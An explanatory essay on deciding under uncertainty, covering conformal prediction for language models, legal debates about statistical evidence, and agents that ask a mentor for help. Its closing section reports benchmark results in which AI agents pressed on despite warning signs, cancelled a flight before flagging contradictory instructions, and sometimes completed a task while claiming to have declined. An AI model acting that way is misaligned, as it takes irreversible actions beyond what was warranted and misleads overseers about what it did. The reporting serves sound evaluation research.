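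More data can improve conditional coverage if the method adapts to the case. Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, trace poor conditional coverage to three sources. The scoring rule may differ from the one that unlimited training data would give, there may be too few calibration cases, and the threshold may come from cases unlike the new one. The first two errors shrink with more data, but the third remains unless the developer adjusts the scores or gives similar cases more weight. *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) gives similar cases more weight by calibrating on the nearest neighbours. It proves a bound on coverage for a single case, provided that outcomes vary regularly around it.

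Assumptions matter even more when a decision depends on what an action would change. A patient either takes a drug or doesn't, so nobody observes both results for the same person. *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* (2026) proves that prediction sets with guaranteed coverage for the difference between the two results must be uninformative, even under the usual assumptions of causal inference. Similarly, a company that wants to know how much more harm deleting a volume would do than keeping it can observe only one of the two outcomes. It can get useful sets only if it makes further assumptions.

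### A floor under the result

Some decision-makers want the highest value-at-risk, a floor that their result will reach with a probability of, say, 95%. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that prediction sets suit these decision-makers well. Someone who knows only that the sets have 95% marginal coverage should apply the worst-case rule to the answers in each set. If the set contains only "unused", the company deletes the volume, and the floor is $100. If the set contains both answers, the company leaves the volume alone, and the floor is $0.

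Kiyani and colleagues also prove that, with well-designed sets, this rule achieves the highest average floor of any policy, even one based on full knowledge of the probabilities. Their algorithm builds such sets from any model and a sample of past cases. In tests on medical diagnosis and recommendations, it gave better results than earlier conformal methods at the same level of safety.

The guarantee is an average over cases, though, so the design that maximizes the average floor gives less coverage to cases where coverage would lower the floor a lot, and makes up for it elsewhere. Suppose 90 of 100 volumes are certain to be unused and each of the other ten has a 50% chance of being in use. With a coverage target of 95%, this design gives all 100 volumes the set "unused". The set is always right for the 90 and right half the time for the ten, so its average coverage is exactly 95%.

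The company therefore deletes all 100 volumes, each with a floor of $100. About 95 of the deletions reach that floor, as guaranteed. The other five destroy live data and cost about $500,000 in total.

Kiyani and colleagues describe an extension that applies the guarantee separately to groups listed in advance. If the ten doubtful volumes were such a group, the company could delete at most one of them. A stricter error level would also help, because below 0.5%, deleting even one of the ten would break the guarantee.

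### Guarantees for a language model's answers

A language model's answer can be any text, so producing a set of all the plausible answers is often impractical. Developers can instead provide a guarantee about abstention, as *Pause and Reflect* (2026) does for models that reason before answering. The model answers a question several times, and the system takes a vote among the answers. The system gives the winning answer only if its confidence in the vote reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains.

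A technique called *conformal risk control* sets the threshold. A confident error is a wrong answer that the system would have given instead of abstaining. With n past questions, the developer chooses the lowest threshold at which

(confident errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 past questions and an α of 5%, the threshold can let through up to 49 confident errors. If the next question is exchangeable with the past ones, the probability of a confident error on it is at most 5%.

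The guarantee limits confident errors as a share of all questions, which is different from the probability that a given answer is wrong. Suppose the system answers only 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 50 of those 100 wrong. Confident errors make up 5% of all questions, so the guarantee holds, although half of the answers are wrong. *Pause and Reflect* acknowledges that a system that always abstains would also satisfy the bound. The answers users see are more accurate than the unfiltered vote only if the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

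*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen et al., 2026) presents a method that guarantees both a minimum probability of answering and a minimum probability of being right. In the paper's experiments, 75% of the answers the system chose to give were right. That may be good enough for a search assistant whose users check the sources, but it is far too low for deleting data without a backup.

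### When the new case differs from the old ones

All these guarantees require the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. Small changes can break this. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the models and questions the same and changed only how they ran the models, varying the *temperature*, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely tokens, and the *quantization*, which saves memory by storing a model's numbers less precisely.

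On a hard multiple-choice test with a 90% coverage target, eight small models averaged 90.2% coverage when the settings matched those used for calibration. When the settings differed, average coverage was 63.9%, and in the worst combination it was 50.8%.

Changing a model's temperature can remove the true answer from a prediction set, even though the model has no new information about the question. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model assigns a probability of 0.30 to the true answer and 0.70 to a wrong one, and that the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.20. The set then contains the true answer. Halving the temperature squares the odds, from 3:7 to 9:49, so the true answer's probability falls to about 0.16 and the set excludes it.

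The effect varied widely. In some of Doula and Mühlhäuser's tests, the same kind of mismatch caused little harm or even made the sets larger than necessary. One safeguard is to calibrate under every setting that might be used and keep the highest threshold. This restores the guarantee for the settings included in the calibration, but not for any others, and it makes the sets larger.

Changing the model can cause the same problem. In a method called conformal factuality, a filter removes doubtful claims from a model's answer so that the remaining claims are all true with a chosen probability. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) calibrated such a filter on claims written by GPT-4 and found that it was not robust when applied to claims from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. A company that upgrades its storage agent should recalibrate, even if its volumes haven't changed.

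If the change is small, the loss of coverage is limited. *C-GRPO* (2026), which builds conformal prediction into the training of a language model, bounds this loss by the *total variation distance* between the old and new cases, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. In its experiments, a model calibrated on school mathematics kept its coverage well above the minimum implied by this bound, even on graduate-level science questions.

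The bound offers little reassurance, though, when the promised error rate is very low. Suppose the company has calibrated for an error rate of 0.00005, and one in 1,000 volumes now belongs to a kind that didn't exist before. If the sets are wrong for every volume of the new kind, the error rate rises to about 0.00105, or 21 times the promised level. The agent can also cause a shift itself by deleting most of the abandoned volumes, which leaves a larger share of the remaining volumes in use.

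### When the agent chooses its cases

The guarantee can also fail when conditions haven't changed, because the agent acts on only some of its outputs. Suppose the company has 1,000 volumes, and the prediction sets for them have 95% coverage. For 800 volumes, the set contains both possible answers, so it can't be wrong. For the other 200, it contains only "unused", and all 50 errors are among these. If the agent deletes those 200 volumes, a quarter of its deletions are wrong, even though coverage over all 1,000 is 95%.

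In general, the error rate among the cases an agent acts on can be as high as α divided by the share of cases it acts on. If the agent deletes 20% of volumes and the company wants at most one error in 1,000 deletions, α can be at most 0.0002, which requires at least 4,999 calibration cases.

The company can instead calibrate only on past volumes that the agent would have proposed for deletion. Those volumes are exchangeable with new proposals if the agent applies the same fixed rule to each volume separately, but not if it compares volumes with one another, for example by picking the ten with the highest confidence from each month's list.

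Calibrated confidence scores hold up better when the agent selects outputs by the score alone. An agent that acts on all outputs with a calibrated score of 0.999, and no others, will still be right 99.9% of the time. But if it selects by anything else, its accuracy can differ from the score, as when all the mistakes fall on the important volumes. An agent told to free as much space as possible starts with the largest volumes, which may well include live databases, since these tend to grow.

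Comparing options causes a further problem, even when every estimate is right on average. In *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026) warn that choosing the option with the best prediction can amplify prediction errors. They relate this to the *optimizer's curse*, which Smith and Winkler described in 2006.

Suppose an agent compares 100 ways to free up space. Each is actually worth $50, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of $20. The highest of 100 such estimates is on average about 2.5 standard errors too high, so the agent picks an option that appears to be worth about $100, and the company gets $50. With ten options, the best would appear to be worth about $81.

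Intervals around the estimates don't protect the company. A 95% interval, here $39 on either side of the estimate, contains the true value for about 95 of the 100 options. But the interval around the option with the highest estimate misses the true value about 92% of the time, because one overestimate of more than $39 among the 100 is enough to produce a misleading winner.

Smith and Winkler correct for this by pulling each estimate towards the average before comparing the options. The right amount depends on how much the options' true values differ. If the options are all equally good, the agent should ignore the differences between its estimates. If their true values vary with a standard deviation of $20, as large as the standard error, it should halve each estimate's distance from the average. An option that looks $50 better than average is then probably about $25 better. The company can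 estimate the right correction from past choices, but only if it recorded the agent's prediction for every option and what the chosen one turned out to be worth.

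## Is a high probability ever enough reason to act on one case?

A company that deletes one storage volume gets a single result, not the average over many deletions. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described a choice with the same problem in *The Doctrine of Chances* (1878). A person must draw one card from either of two packs, with no second draw. One pack has 25 red cards and one black card, and the other has 25 black cards and one red card. A red card brings eternal happiness and a black card brings everlasting misery.

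Peirce thought it would be foolish not to choose the mostly red pack. But he also thought that probability means nothing for a single case, because it describes how often a kind of inference succeeds when people keep repeating it. The person draws only one card, so it isn't obvious why the fact that 25 of the pack's 26 cards are red is a reason to choose it.

### One draw and no long run

Peirce answered that rational people have to care about more than their own fate. Hilary Putnam explains in *Rationality in Decision Theory and in Ethics* that someone who identifies with an unlimited community of inquirers has a reason to choose the mostly red pack, because members of that community will succeed more often if they all follow the probabilities.

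Putnam doesn't believe that people should follow the probabilities because that policy helps others. Someone who will be tortured unless they draw a red card would choose the mostly red pack for their own sake, not to support a policy that helps other people. He also rejects the more common view that people should follow the probabilities because they will succeed more often over a lifetime, since that reason would weaken as they grew old and had fewer choices left. Saying that it is reasonable to expect what is probable doesn't help either, because it only repeats the advice. Putnam concludes that we have a basic obligation to follow the probabilities, even in a choice that comes only once, and that he can't derive this obligation from anything else.

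Decision theorists reply that acting on a probability in a single case can be justified without appealing to the long run. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if a person's preferences between gambles obey a few axioms, we can give each outcome a number, its *utility*, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Leonard Savage later derived the probabilities from preferences as well. None of the axioms requires the gambles to be repeated, so someone who follows the probabilities in a single case is keeping their preferences consistent.

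Putnam also has doubts about the axioms, which require that of any two options, either one is better or both are exactly equal in value. Suppose someone is torn between a religious life and a life of pleasure. They would rather have the life of pleasure with a responsive lover than with an unresponsive one, but they may have no preference between the religious life and either of these. The axioms rule this out, because if both lives of pleasure were equal in value to the religious life, they would have to be equal to each other. A company may have the same difficulty if it can't say how a customer's lost photographs compare with a storage bill. It then has no figure for the loss L in the threshold formula.

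Peirce's choice doesn't require so much, since it has only two outcomes. Number the cards in each pack from 1 to 26, so that cards 1 to 25 are red in the first pack and only card 26 is red in the second. The argument then has three steps:

1. If there is no reason to expect one number more than another, it doesn't matter which number wins. The second pack is therefore as good as a pack in which only card 1 is red.
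2. The first pack also wins on card 1, and it wins on cards 2 to 25 as well.
3. Whichever number comes up, the first pack does at least as well as the pack in which only card 1 is red, and for 24 of the numbers it does better. It is therefore better than that pack, and better than the second pack too.

This argument is about one draw and doesn't use an average, so it works even if eternal happiness and misery have infinite value and the expected value is undefined. Putnam could say that he has no further reason for the first step. But it is easier to accept that 26 shuffled cards are alike than a bare instruction to follow the probabilities.

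So having only one case doesn't by itself rule out acting on a high probability. The difficulty for the storage volume is in the first step, treating it like all the other quiet volumes. It wasn't picked at random from them, so grouping it with them means choosing a reference class.

### The puzzle of statistical evidence

Courts often refuse to act on a high probability. In 1941, a bus forced Betty Smith to drive into a parked car in Winthrop, Massachusetts, and didn't stop. She sued the only company that ran a bus line on that street. The philosopher Martin Smith points out in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* that the usual standard for civil cases required her to show only that her claim was more likely true than false, and it was. She still lost both the case and her appeal.

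Philosophers and lawyers usually discuss simpler, invented cases. In one, a bus injures someone, and the only evidence is that the Blue-Bus company runs 90% of the buses in town. Most people think a court shouldn't hold the company liable on that evidence, but should if an eyewitness says the bus was one of the company's, even though eyewitnesses may well be wrong more than 10% of the time.

Suppose a thousand people attend an event at a stadium, but only ten have bought tickets. The organisers sue John, who was there. The probability that he gatecrashed is 99%, but it seems wrong to find against him on this evidence alone. If it were enough, the organisers could also win against everyone else who attended, including the ten who paid.

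A stricter standard of proof wouldn't solve the problem. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines that Tice and Simonson independently shoot at a man they both hate. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five. One pellet kills the man, and nobody can tell whose it was. The probability that Tice killed him is 95%. Thomson cites a survey in which more than two thirds of judges equated "beyond a reasonable doubt" with a probability of 95% or less. Yet few people would be comfortable convicting Tice of murder, as opposed to attempted murder. The discomfort would remain even if Tice had fired more pellets and the probability were higher.

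### A missing causal link

Thomson suggests that what people miss in these cases is evidence with a suitable causal connection to the defendant's guilt. Her main example is an accident caused by a taxi in a town where Red Cab runs six of every ten taxis. She describes three kinds of connection that would count:

- The guilt explains the evidence. A witness says the taxi looked red, and it looked red because it was.
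- The evidence explains the guilt. Red Cab had just given its drivers a party that turned into a drunken brawl.
- Something else explains both. A red taxi with a drunk driver crashed four blocks further on, and the driver's drunkenness would explain both accidents.

Red Cab's share of the taxis has none of these connections to the accident. But Thomson doesn't object to all statistical evidence. If the racial makeup of a company's workforce differs greatly from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both the difference and the company's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

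Thomson thinks the connection matters because without it a jury is right only by luck. Suppose Alfred believes that Bert will lose a lottery because Bert has only five of the 100 tickets. Alice believes that Bertha will lose hers because the seller tore up Bertha's stub before the draw. If Bert and Bertha both lose, Alfred was right by luck, while the torn stub guaranteed that Alice was right. Thomson has considerable sympathy for the view that it is unjust to hold someone liable when the verdict, if true, is true only by luck.

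Michael Blome-Tillmann, in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, objects to the view that evidence can justify a verdict only if the defendant's guilt caused it. An innocent defendant has no guilt to cause the evidence, so on this view a court could never be justified in relying on honest but mistaken testimony. In another of his cases, Hannah is the first to climb the fence, and hundreds follow. Her gatecrashing caused the statistics that the organisers use against her, but these statistics still don't seem enough to justify a verdict against her.

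Thomson's wording largely avoids both objections. She requires only that the jury be sufficiently sure of a causal connection, which it can be even when the testimony is false. And a court that knows only how many people gatecrashed has no reason to think that Hannah started it. Thomson herself raises a harder problem, which is that evidence with a causal connection need not make guilt any more probable than statistics do. If two defendants are equally likely to be innocent, convicting either is equally likely to be a mistake, even if only one of them faces evidence with a causal connection.

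### Sensitivity to the truth

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, begin with two lottery tickets. The first had a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and its owner hasn't heard the result. The second had better odds, but its owner has read the winning numbers in a newspaper and they didn't match. Allowing for misprints, the chance that the second ticket won is also one in a million. Most people would say only the second owner knows their ticket lost.

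Enoch and colleagues explain the difference by asking what each owner would have believed if their ticket had won. The first would still have thought it had lost, while the second would probably have learned from the newspaper that it had won. A belief is *sensitive* if the person would probably not have held it had it been false.

Verdicts based on statistics alone usually fail this test. If John had bought a ticket, the court would have had almost the same figures and would still have found against him. With an eyewitness watching the fence, he would probably not have been taken to court if he had bought one.

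There are exceptions in both directions. In one of Blome-Tillmann's cases, Sarah is on her way to watch a game at the pub when she sees people climbing into the stadium and joins them. If she hadn't gatecrashed, she would have been in the pub and nobody would have sued her, so a verdict against her is sensitive, even though the only evidence is that she was there and that most people there hadn't paid. Conversely, if an honest eyewitness is mistaken, the verdict can't be sensitive, but the court was still right to rely on the testimony.

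Smith adds that a court often can't tell whether its evidence is sensitive without first deciding whether the defendant is guilty. If Sarah did pay, a verdict against her is false and therefore insensitive. Enoch and colleagues claim only that sensitivity matches the intuition in enough central cases. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) argue that their account can handle the counterexamples. A match in central cases may be enough to explain the intuition, but a court needs a test it can apply to the evidence before it.

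Enoch and colleagues don't think that courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They imagine parents choosing a legal system for their children. One system requires courts to know that a defendant is guilty before convicting, and the other is less strict about knowledge but convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism. They base their defense of courts' reluctance to rely on statistical evidence on the incentives that verdicts create instead, an idea they take from Chris Sanchirico's work on evidence about a defendant's character.

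Suppose a ticket costs $20, the fine for gatecrashing is $200, and the court fines everyone in the stadium because nearly all of them gatecrashed. John then pays $220 if he buys a ticket and $200 if he doesn't, so fining everyone gives him a reason to gatecrash. Now suppose the court relies on guards, whose testimony leads to fines for 70% of gatecrashers and 5% of people who paid. On average, John then pays $140 if he gatecrashes and $30 if he buys a ticket.

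### Errors that need explaining

Smith proposes that courts require *normic support* as well as a high enough probability. Evidence gives a conclusion normic support if, given that evidence, the conclusion's falsehood would require more explanation than its truth. If an eyewitness says the bus was a Blue-Bus bus and it wasn't, something must explain the mistake, such as the witness lying or another company copying the logo. If the evidence is only that Blue-Bus runs 90% of the buses, and the bus belonged to another company, no such explanation is needed.

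Unlike sensitivity, normic support doesn't depend on whether the defendant is guilty, so a court can assess it from the evidence alone. The table compares the three accounts on four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Did guilt cause it? | Is a verdict based on it sensitive? | Does it give normic support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market share of 90% | No | No | No |
| Accurate eyewitness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
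| Honest but mistaken eyewitness | No | No | Yes |
| DNA database match with the real culprit | Yes | Yes | No, according to Smith |

The last row is a problem for Smith. Police sometimes identify a suspect only by searching a database for DNA found at a crime scene. If the match is a coincidence, nothing further explains it, so Smith's standard would block a conviction based on the match alone. Marcello Di Bello's *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support* discusses a Tennessee case in which an appeal court upheld such a conviction. The probability that a random person would match was between one in 5 billion and one in 185 billion, depending on the reference population.

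Di Bello then argues that if the possibility of a chance match rules out DNA evidence, it rules out nearly all other evidence too. Two people could share fingerprints by chance, and an eyewitness could pick out an innocent person who happens to look like the culprit. Smith could reply that such a close resemblance is itself an unusual circumstance, but a shared DNA profile is far more unusual.

Bare statistics can also give normic support. In *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, Blome-Tillmann imagines a bullfight that 1,000 people attend and only 300 pay for. Anti-bullfighting activists leave flyers claiming responsibility. One attendee, Luis, is a 22-year-old political science student, and surveys show that most people of his age and education disapprove of bullfighting. If he had paid, we would want to know why, so the evidence gives normic support to the claim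 that he gatecrashed. Yet it still seems wrong to find against him. In *Legal Standards of Proof*, Paul Silva responds to such exceptions by arguing that normic support can still solve the puzzle.

Smith admits that his theory doesn't yet explain why normic support should matter in law. Without such an explanation, it is hard to see why a defendant should prefer a trial with a larger risk of a mistake that can be explained over a trial with a smaller risk of a mistake that can't.

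### The case for trusting the statistics

Perhaps the intuition is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, most legal probabilists treat the probabilities in a trial as degrees of belief based on the evidence. On this view, a 90% market share is better evidence than testimony that makes the claim 80% likely.

Daniel Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, suggests that statistics may only make the risk of error obvious, while testimony leaves it vague. He doubts that this difference matters much morally, but thinks the intuition that it does is persistent enough to deserve a closer look. David Papineau (2019), in *The disvalue of knowledge*, goes further, arguing that the concept of knowledge is a relic that distorts how criminal courts use statistics. Ross argues that considering all that justice requires should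 make us rethink the Blue-Bus case in particular.

The probabilists have a strong point about accuracy. Suppose there are 100 such accidents, and Blue-Bus buses cause 90 of them. A court that always finds against Blue-Bus is wrong ten times, while one that never does is wrong 90 times and each time leaves an injured person without compensation.

But the error count doesn't reflect who pays. If the court always blames Blue-Bus, the company pays for all 100 accidents and its competitors pay for none, however carelessly their drivers behave. Blome-Tillmann notes that courts have sometimes avoided this by dividing the cost according to market share. Blue-Bus would then pay 90% of each claim, which comes to the right total over the 100 accidents. The court would use the probability to divide the cost, without declaring that Blue-Bus caused any particular accident.

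### Acting only on what one knows

In a 2008 paper, *Knowledge and Action*, John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley argued that even in ordinary choices, people should treat something as a reason for acting only if they know it. Suppose someone holds one of 10,000 tickets in a lottery with a $5,000 prize, and a friend offers one cent for it. The owner thinks, "This ticket will lose, so it's worth nothing, and a cent is better than nothing." Selling would be a mistake, and Hawthorne and Stanley's view explains what is wrong with the reasoning. The owner doesn't know that the ticket will lose, even though it is 99.99% likely to.

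Expected value also explains the mistake, since the ticket is worth 50 cents on average, and it gives the right answer when the friend offers 60 cents. The owner still doesn't know that the ticket will lose, but selling is now reasonable for anyone who cares only about the average.

Insurance is a clearer problem for the knowledge rule. Suppose the chance that a $300,000 house will burn down this year is one in 1,000. The owner doesn't know that it will burn down and is almost certain that it won't, but paying $400 for insurance is sensible. Enoch and colleagues give the example of avoiding sandwiches from a deli with a questionable record, which doesn't require knowing that today's sandwich is bad.

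Hawthorne and Stanley can answer that the homeowner does act on knowledge of the one-in-1,000 risk. This answer keeps the rule but makes it much weaker. An engineer couldn't reason from "this volume is unused" but could reason from "99.9% of volumes like this one are unused", which again means comparing a probability with the action threshold.

The weaker rule still requires the engineer to know the probability. That is reasonable for routine deletions, because the company can collect the thousands of past cases it needs. It is too much to ask when a service will fail within minutes and nobody knows the probability. The engineer then has to act on the best estimate available.

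### When the stakes affect belief

The knowledge rule can also justify skipping a worthwhile inspection. If knowing that a volume is unused were always enough to justify deleting it, an engineer who remembered emptying it last month could delete it without looking again. But at the usual stakes, a $5 inspection is worthwhile unless the chance of a mistake is below one in 20,000.

Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, who developed their view from 2002 onwards, would say that at these stakes the engineer doesn't know. In one of their examples, a traveller asks a stranger whether a train stops at Foxboro. If the traveller is only curious, the stranger's "yes" is enough. If the traveller's career depends on reaching Foxboro soon, it would be wise to check with someone else. Fantl and McGrath conclude that in the second case the traveller isn't yet justified in believing that the train stops there,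 although the evidence is the same. Philosophers call this effect of practical interests on justification *pragmatic encroachment*.

Suppose two engineers have the same evidence, which makes it 99.8% likely that a volume is unused. One is writing an inventory, where a mistake would hardly matter, and the other is deciding whether to delete the volume. Under the threshold rule, both should be equally confident, but deletion requires a probability above 99.9%. Fantl and McGrath's view differs from this rule because the stakes can affect what the engineers know, so the first may know that the volume is unused while the second doesn't.

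Critics find it odd that someone could lose knowledge because the stakes rose and regain it when they fell. Thomson's treatment of a similar case avoids this. If you ask whether there is cold chicken in the icebox, I can say I know there is, because I put some there this morning. But if a mistake would have terrible consequences for you, I should get up and look before saying so. In Thomson's view, the stakes affect what I may tell you, because "I know" invites you to rely on me, but they don't affect whether I know.

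On either view, the second engineer should leave the volume alone or inspect it, but it still matters where the stakes enter the calculation. Djulbegovic and colleagues warned against counting the same consideration in both the probability and the payoffs. Suppose the storage agent's true chance of being right is 99.95%, and a developer trains it to report 99.8% whenever a deletion is dangerous. The score is then no longer calibrated, and the company compares it with a threshold that already reflects the danger, so it rejects a deletion that would gain about $50 on average.

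Rima Basu and Sarah Moss have defended different forms of *moral encroachment*, the view that the risk of wronging someone can raise the amount of evidence a belief requires. A common example involves the black historian John Hope Franklin. In 1995 he was hosting a dinner at a Washington club when a woman took him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. Suppose nearly every other black man in the building worked there. Her belief would have been probable on that evidence, but Franklin would still have had good reason to resent it.

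Smith takes a similar view of Joe, who carries a television out of a store on a day when people stole 99 of the 100 televisions that left it. Smith thinks that anyone who concludes that Joe is a thief does him an injustice, even if they never mention it. But Smith allows that someone could justifiably believe Joe is *very likely* to be a thief. A decision-maker can therefore act on the high probability, for example by asking Joe for a receipt, without concluding that he stole anything.

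### Choosing an action and judging a person

In a choice under risk, a high probability can be enough reason to act on a single case if it is the best estimate available and the action is better than the alternatives, including checking first or waiting. The decision-maker doesn't also need a causal link, sensitivity or normic support. If two volumes have the same probability of being unused, and no further information is available about either, the company should treat them alike, whether the probability comes from base rates or from looking at the files.

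Sensitivity still matters indirectly, because it shows what a check could add. Suppose one volume has a 0.999 probability of being unused because 99.9% of quiet volumes are unused. It would have the same score even if it were in use, so looking inside could reveal something new. Suppose another volume has the same score because someone has already looked inside. Looking again may well repeat any mistake made the first time. It is therefore usually better to spend $5 on checking the first volume.

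Blame and punishment require more than a high probability, and raising L in the threshold formula doesn't capture the difference. However bad it is to convict an innocent person, the threshold stays below 1, so the probability of guilt would always exceed it if enough of the crowd were gatecrashers. A company can reasonably delete 10,000 volumes knowing that ten of them are in use, if the savings are worth the loss. A court that convicted everyone in the stadium would also know that ten of them had paid, and those ten could fairly complain that nothing they did could have changed the verdict. Someone convicted because an honest witness misidentified them suffers just as much, but the court relied on evidence that would probably have cleared them if the witness had seen properly.

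Some decisions impose a burden on a person without blaming them. If a bank's model gives a 99% probability that a payment is fraudulent, that can justify holding the payment for an hour while someone calls the customer, but it doesn't justify telling the customer's employer that the customer is a fraudster. Confining an offender because of a risk score is a much harder case. If the purpose is only to protect other people, as in a quarantine, a probability could in principle be enough, provided the court counts the harm to the offender in full and looks for milder measures first. If the confinement is a punishment, a prediction can't justify it, because the offender hasn't done what the court would be punishing.

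Deleting a storage volume can also wrong someone if the files belong to a customer. The company would keep the $100 in savings, while the customer would bear most of any loss. Even if the savings outweigh the expected loss, the customer can object that the company had no right to take that risk with their files. Getting the customer's consent might resolve that objection, but a more accurate probability wouldn't.

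## Can a system be relied on to stop and ask when it is unsure?

If an engineer is available, the storage agent can ask them about a volume before deleting it. Given what is usually at stake, a check that takes little effort is nearly always worth making, and asking someone who knows the volume often takes the least effort. But the agent has to recognise when to ask, and agents' stated confidence often fails to distinguish right outputs from wrong ones.

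### A mathematical model of asking for help

Most learning algorithms try many kinds of action and see what works, which is unacceptable when a single mistake can't be undone. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can learn by asking instead. The agent faces T situations in turn. In each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product of the payoffs:

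μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

Small risks therefore add up over many rounds. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life people find out whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

As T grows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe should approach the mentor's, and the share of rounds in which it asks should fall towards zero. To make this possible, Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that what the mentor did in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Under this assumption, copying the mentor's action from another situation lowers the payoff by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

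With this assumption, an agent that asks its mentor for help in an ever smaller share of rounds is still almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would certainly avoid one.

Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, with a coin toss deciding which of two actions is safe in each. Asking about one section reveals nothing about the others. If the agent faces a million situations and asks 1,000 times, it never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, and it picks the wrong action in about half of those. Local generalization limits the harm, so each wrong action adds an average catastrophe risk of only one in 40,000. But the agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

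The positive result requires the mentor's behaviour to be learnable. The mentor must follow a fixed policy from a set that the agent knows in advance, and the set must be simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. "Delete volumes that have been quiet for more than a certain number of days" could be such a policy, with only the number of days unknown. The algorithm then works roughly as follows:

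1. Give each candidate policy a weight, and pick one at random according to the weights.
2. If the mentor has taken the action this policy recommends in a similar enough situation, take it. Otherwise, ask.
3. Occasionally ask at random as well, and lower the weights of the policies that disagree with the mentor's answer.

The weights keep the number of mistakes small, and the similarity test limits the harm from each. If L is 1 and the agent acts only within a distance of 0.001 of a known case, 20 mistakes raise the risk of catastrophe by at most two percentage points. Plaut and colleagues tighten the similarity test as T grows, which makes the total extra risk approach zero.

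*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions permanently change the situations they face later. These agents must also do useful work, so they can't refuse everything. If one untried action leads to high rewards forever and another to low rewards forever, an agent on its own can find out which is which only by risking a permanent mistake. With a mentor, under similar assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its requests for help become rarer.

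The requests become rarer very slowly, though. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on requests over T decisions grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). For a million decisions, ignoring constants, the bound is about 32,000 requests when n is 1 and about 530,000 when n is 10. The researchers say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded cases could greatly reduce the number of requests.

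### What the agent and the mentor must get right

These theorems assume that the agent can perfectly measure how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk instead jumped just above 3 mm, a description that treated size as a smooth scale would make a dangerous case look familiar. A description that reflected the jump would put the two spots far apart. The agent needs only the distance to the nearest known case, not the description itself. But Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that reliably recognising unfamiliar inputs is still a major open problem.

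This condition is the hardest for the storage agent to meet. If the agent sees only traffic, a disaster archive looks familiar, so it has no reason to ask. The condition can't be dropped, because Plaut and colleagues prove that catastrophe can be unavoidable without it, even when the mentor's policy comes from a simple set.

The theorems also guarantee only that the agent will do about as well as the mentor. If an engineer would wrongly delete one volume in 1,000, an agent that learns from the engineer may do the same. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to use the agent if no such mentor exists.

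An agent without a mentor could decline to act in unfamiliar situations. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) shows that this can work under some conditions, but not if every situation is far from the familiar ones, because the agent then has no safe way to explore.

### When one detail makes the action wrong

Language-model agents don't follow these algorithms. They have to recognise a reason to stop from instructions, records and the results of their own commands. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail of the instructions, the data or the available tools, so that the agent should act in one and refuse or ask in the other.

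In a pair for the storage agent, both versions might tell it to delete a volume called "test-7". In the first version, every record lists the volume as unused, while in the second, one record lists it as live. An agent that always deletes gets only the first version right, and an agent that always refuses gets only the second. Both score zero, because a pair counts only if the agent gets both versions right. An agent that acts at random scores at most 25%.

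Of the 17 models tested, 13 scored below 50%. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, but they made different mistakes. Gemini acted correctly in 90.5% of the tasks that called for action and stopped in 65.4% of the others. For Opus, the figures were 76.5% and 79.0%. Multiplying each model's two figures gives 59% and 60%, close to the actual scores, as one would expect if a model's ability to do a task were almost unrelated to its stopping when it should. Liu and colleagues found a similar lack of connection within each model.

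In some tasks, the reason to stop, such as a failed tool or conflicting records, appeared only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had received the warning sign in a tool's output and carried on.

Sometimes agents voiced their doubts too late. Seven models cancelled a flight, which would have left the traveller without a seat, before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where agents should have stopped, they completed the task and then claimed to have declined. Anyone who read only the final message would think the agent had not done the task, so Liu and colleagues also checked the command log.

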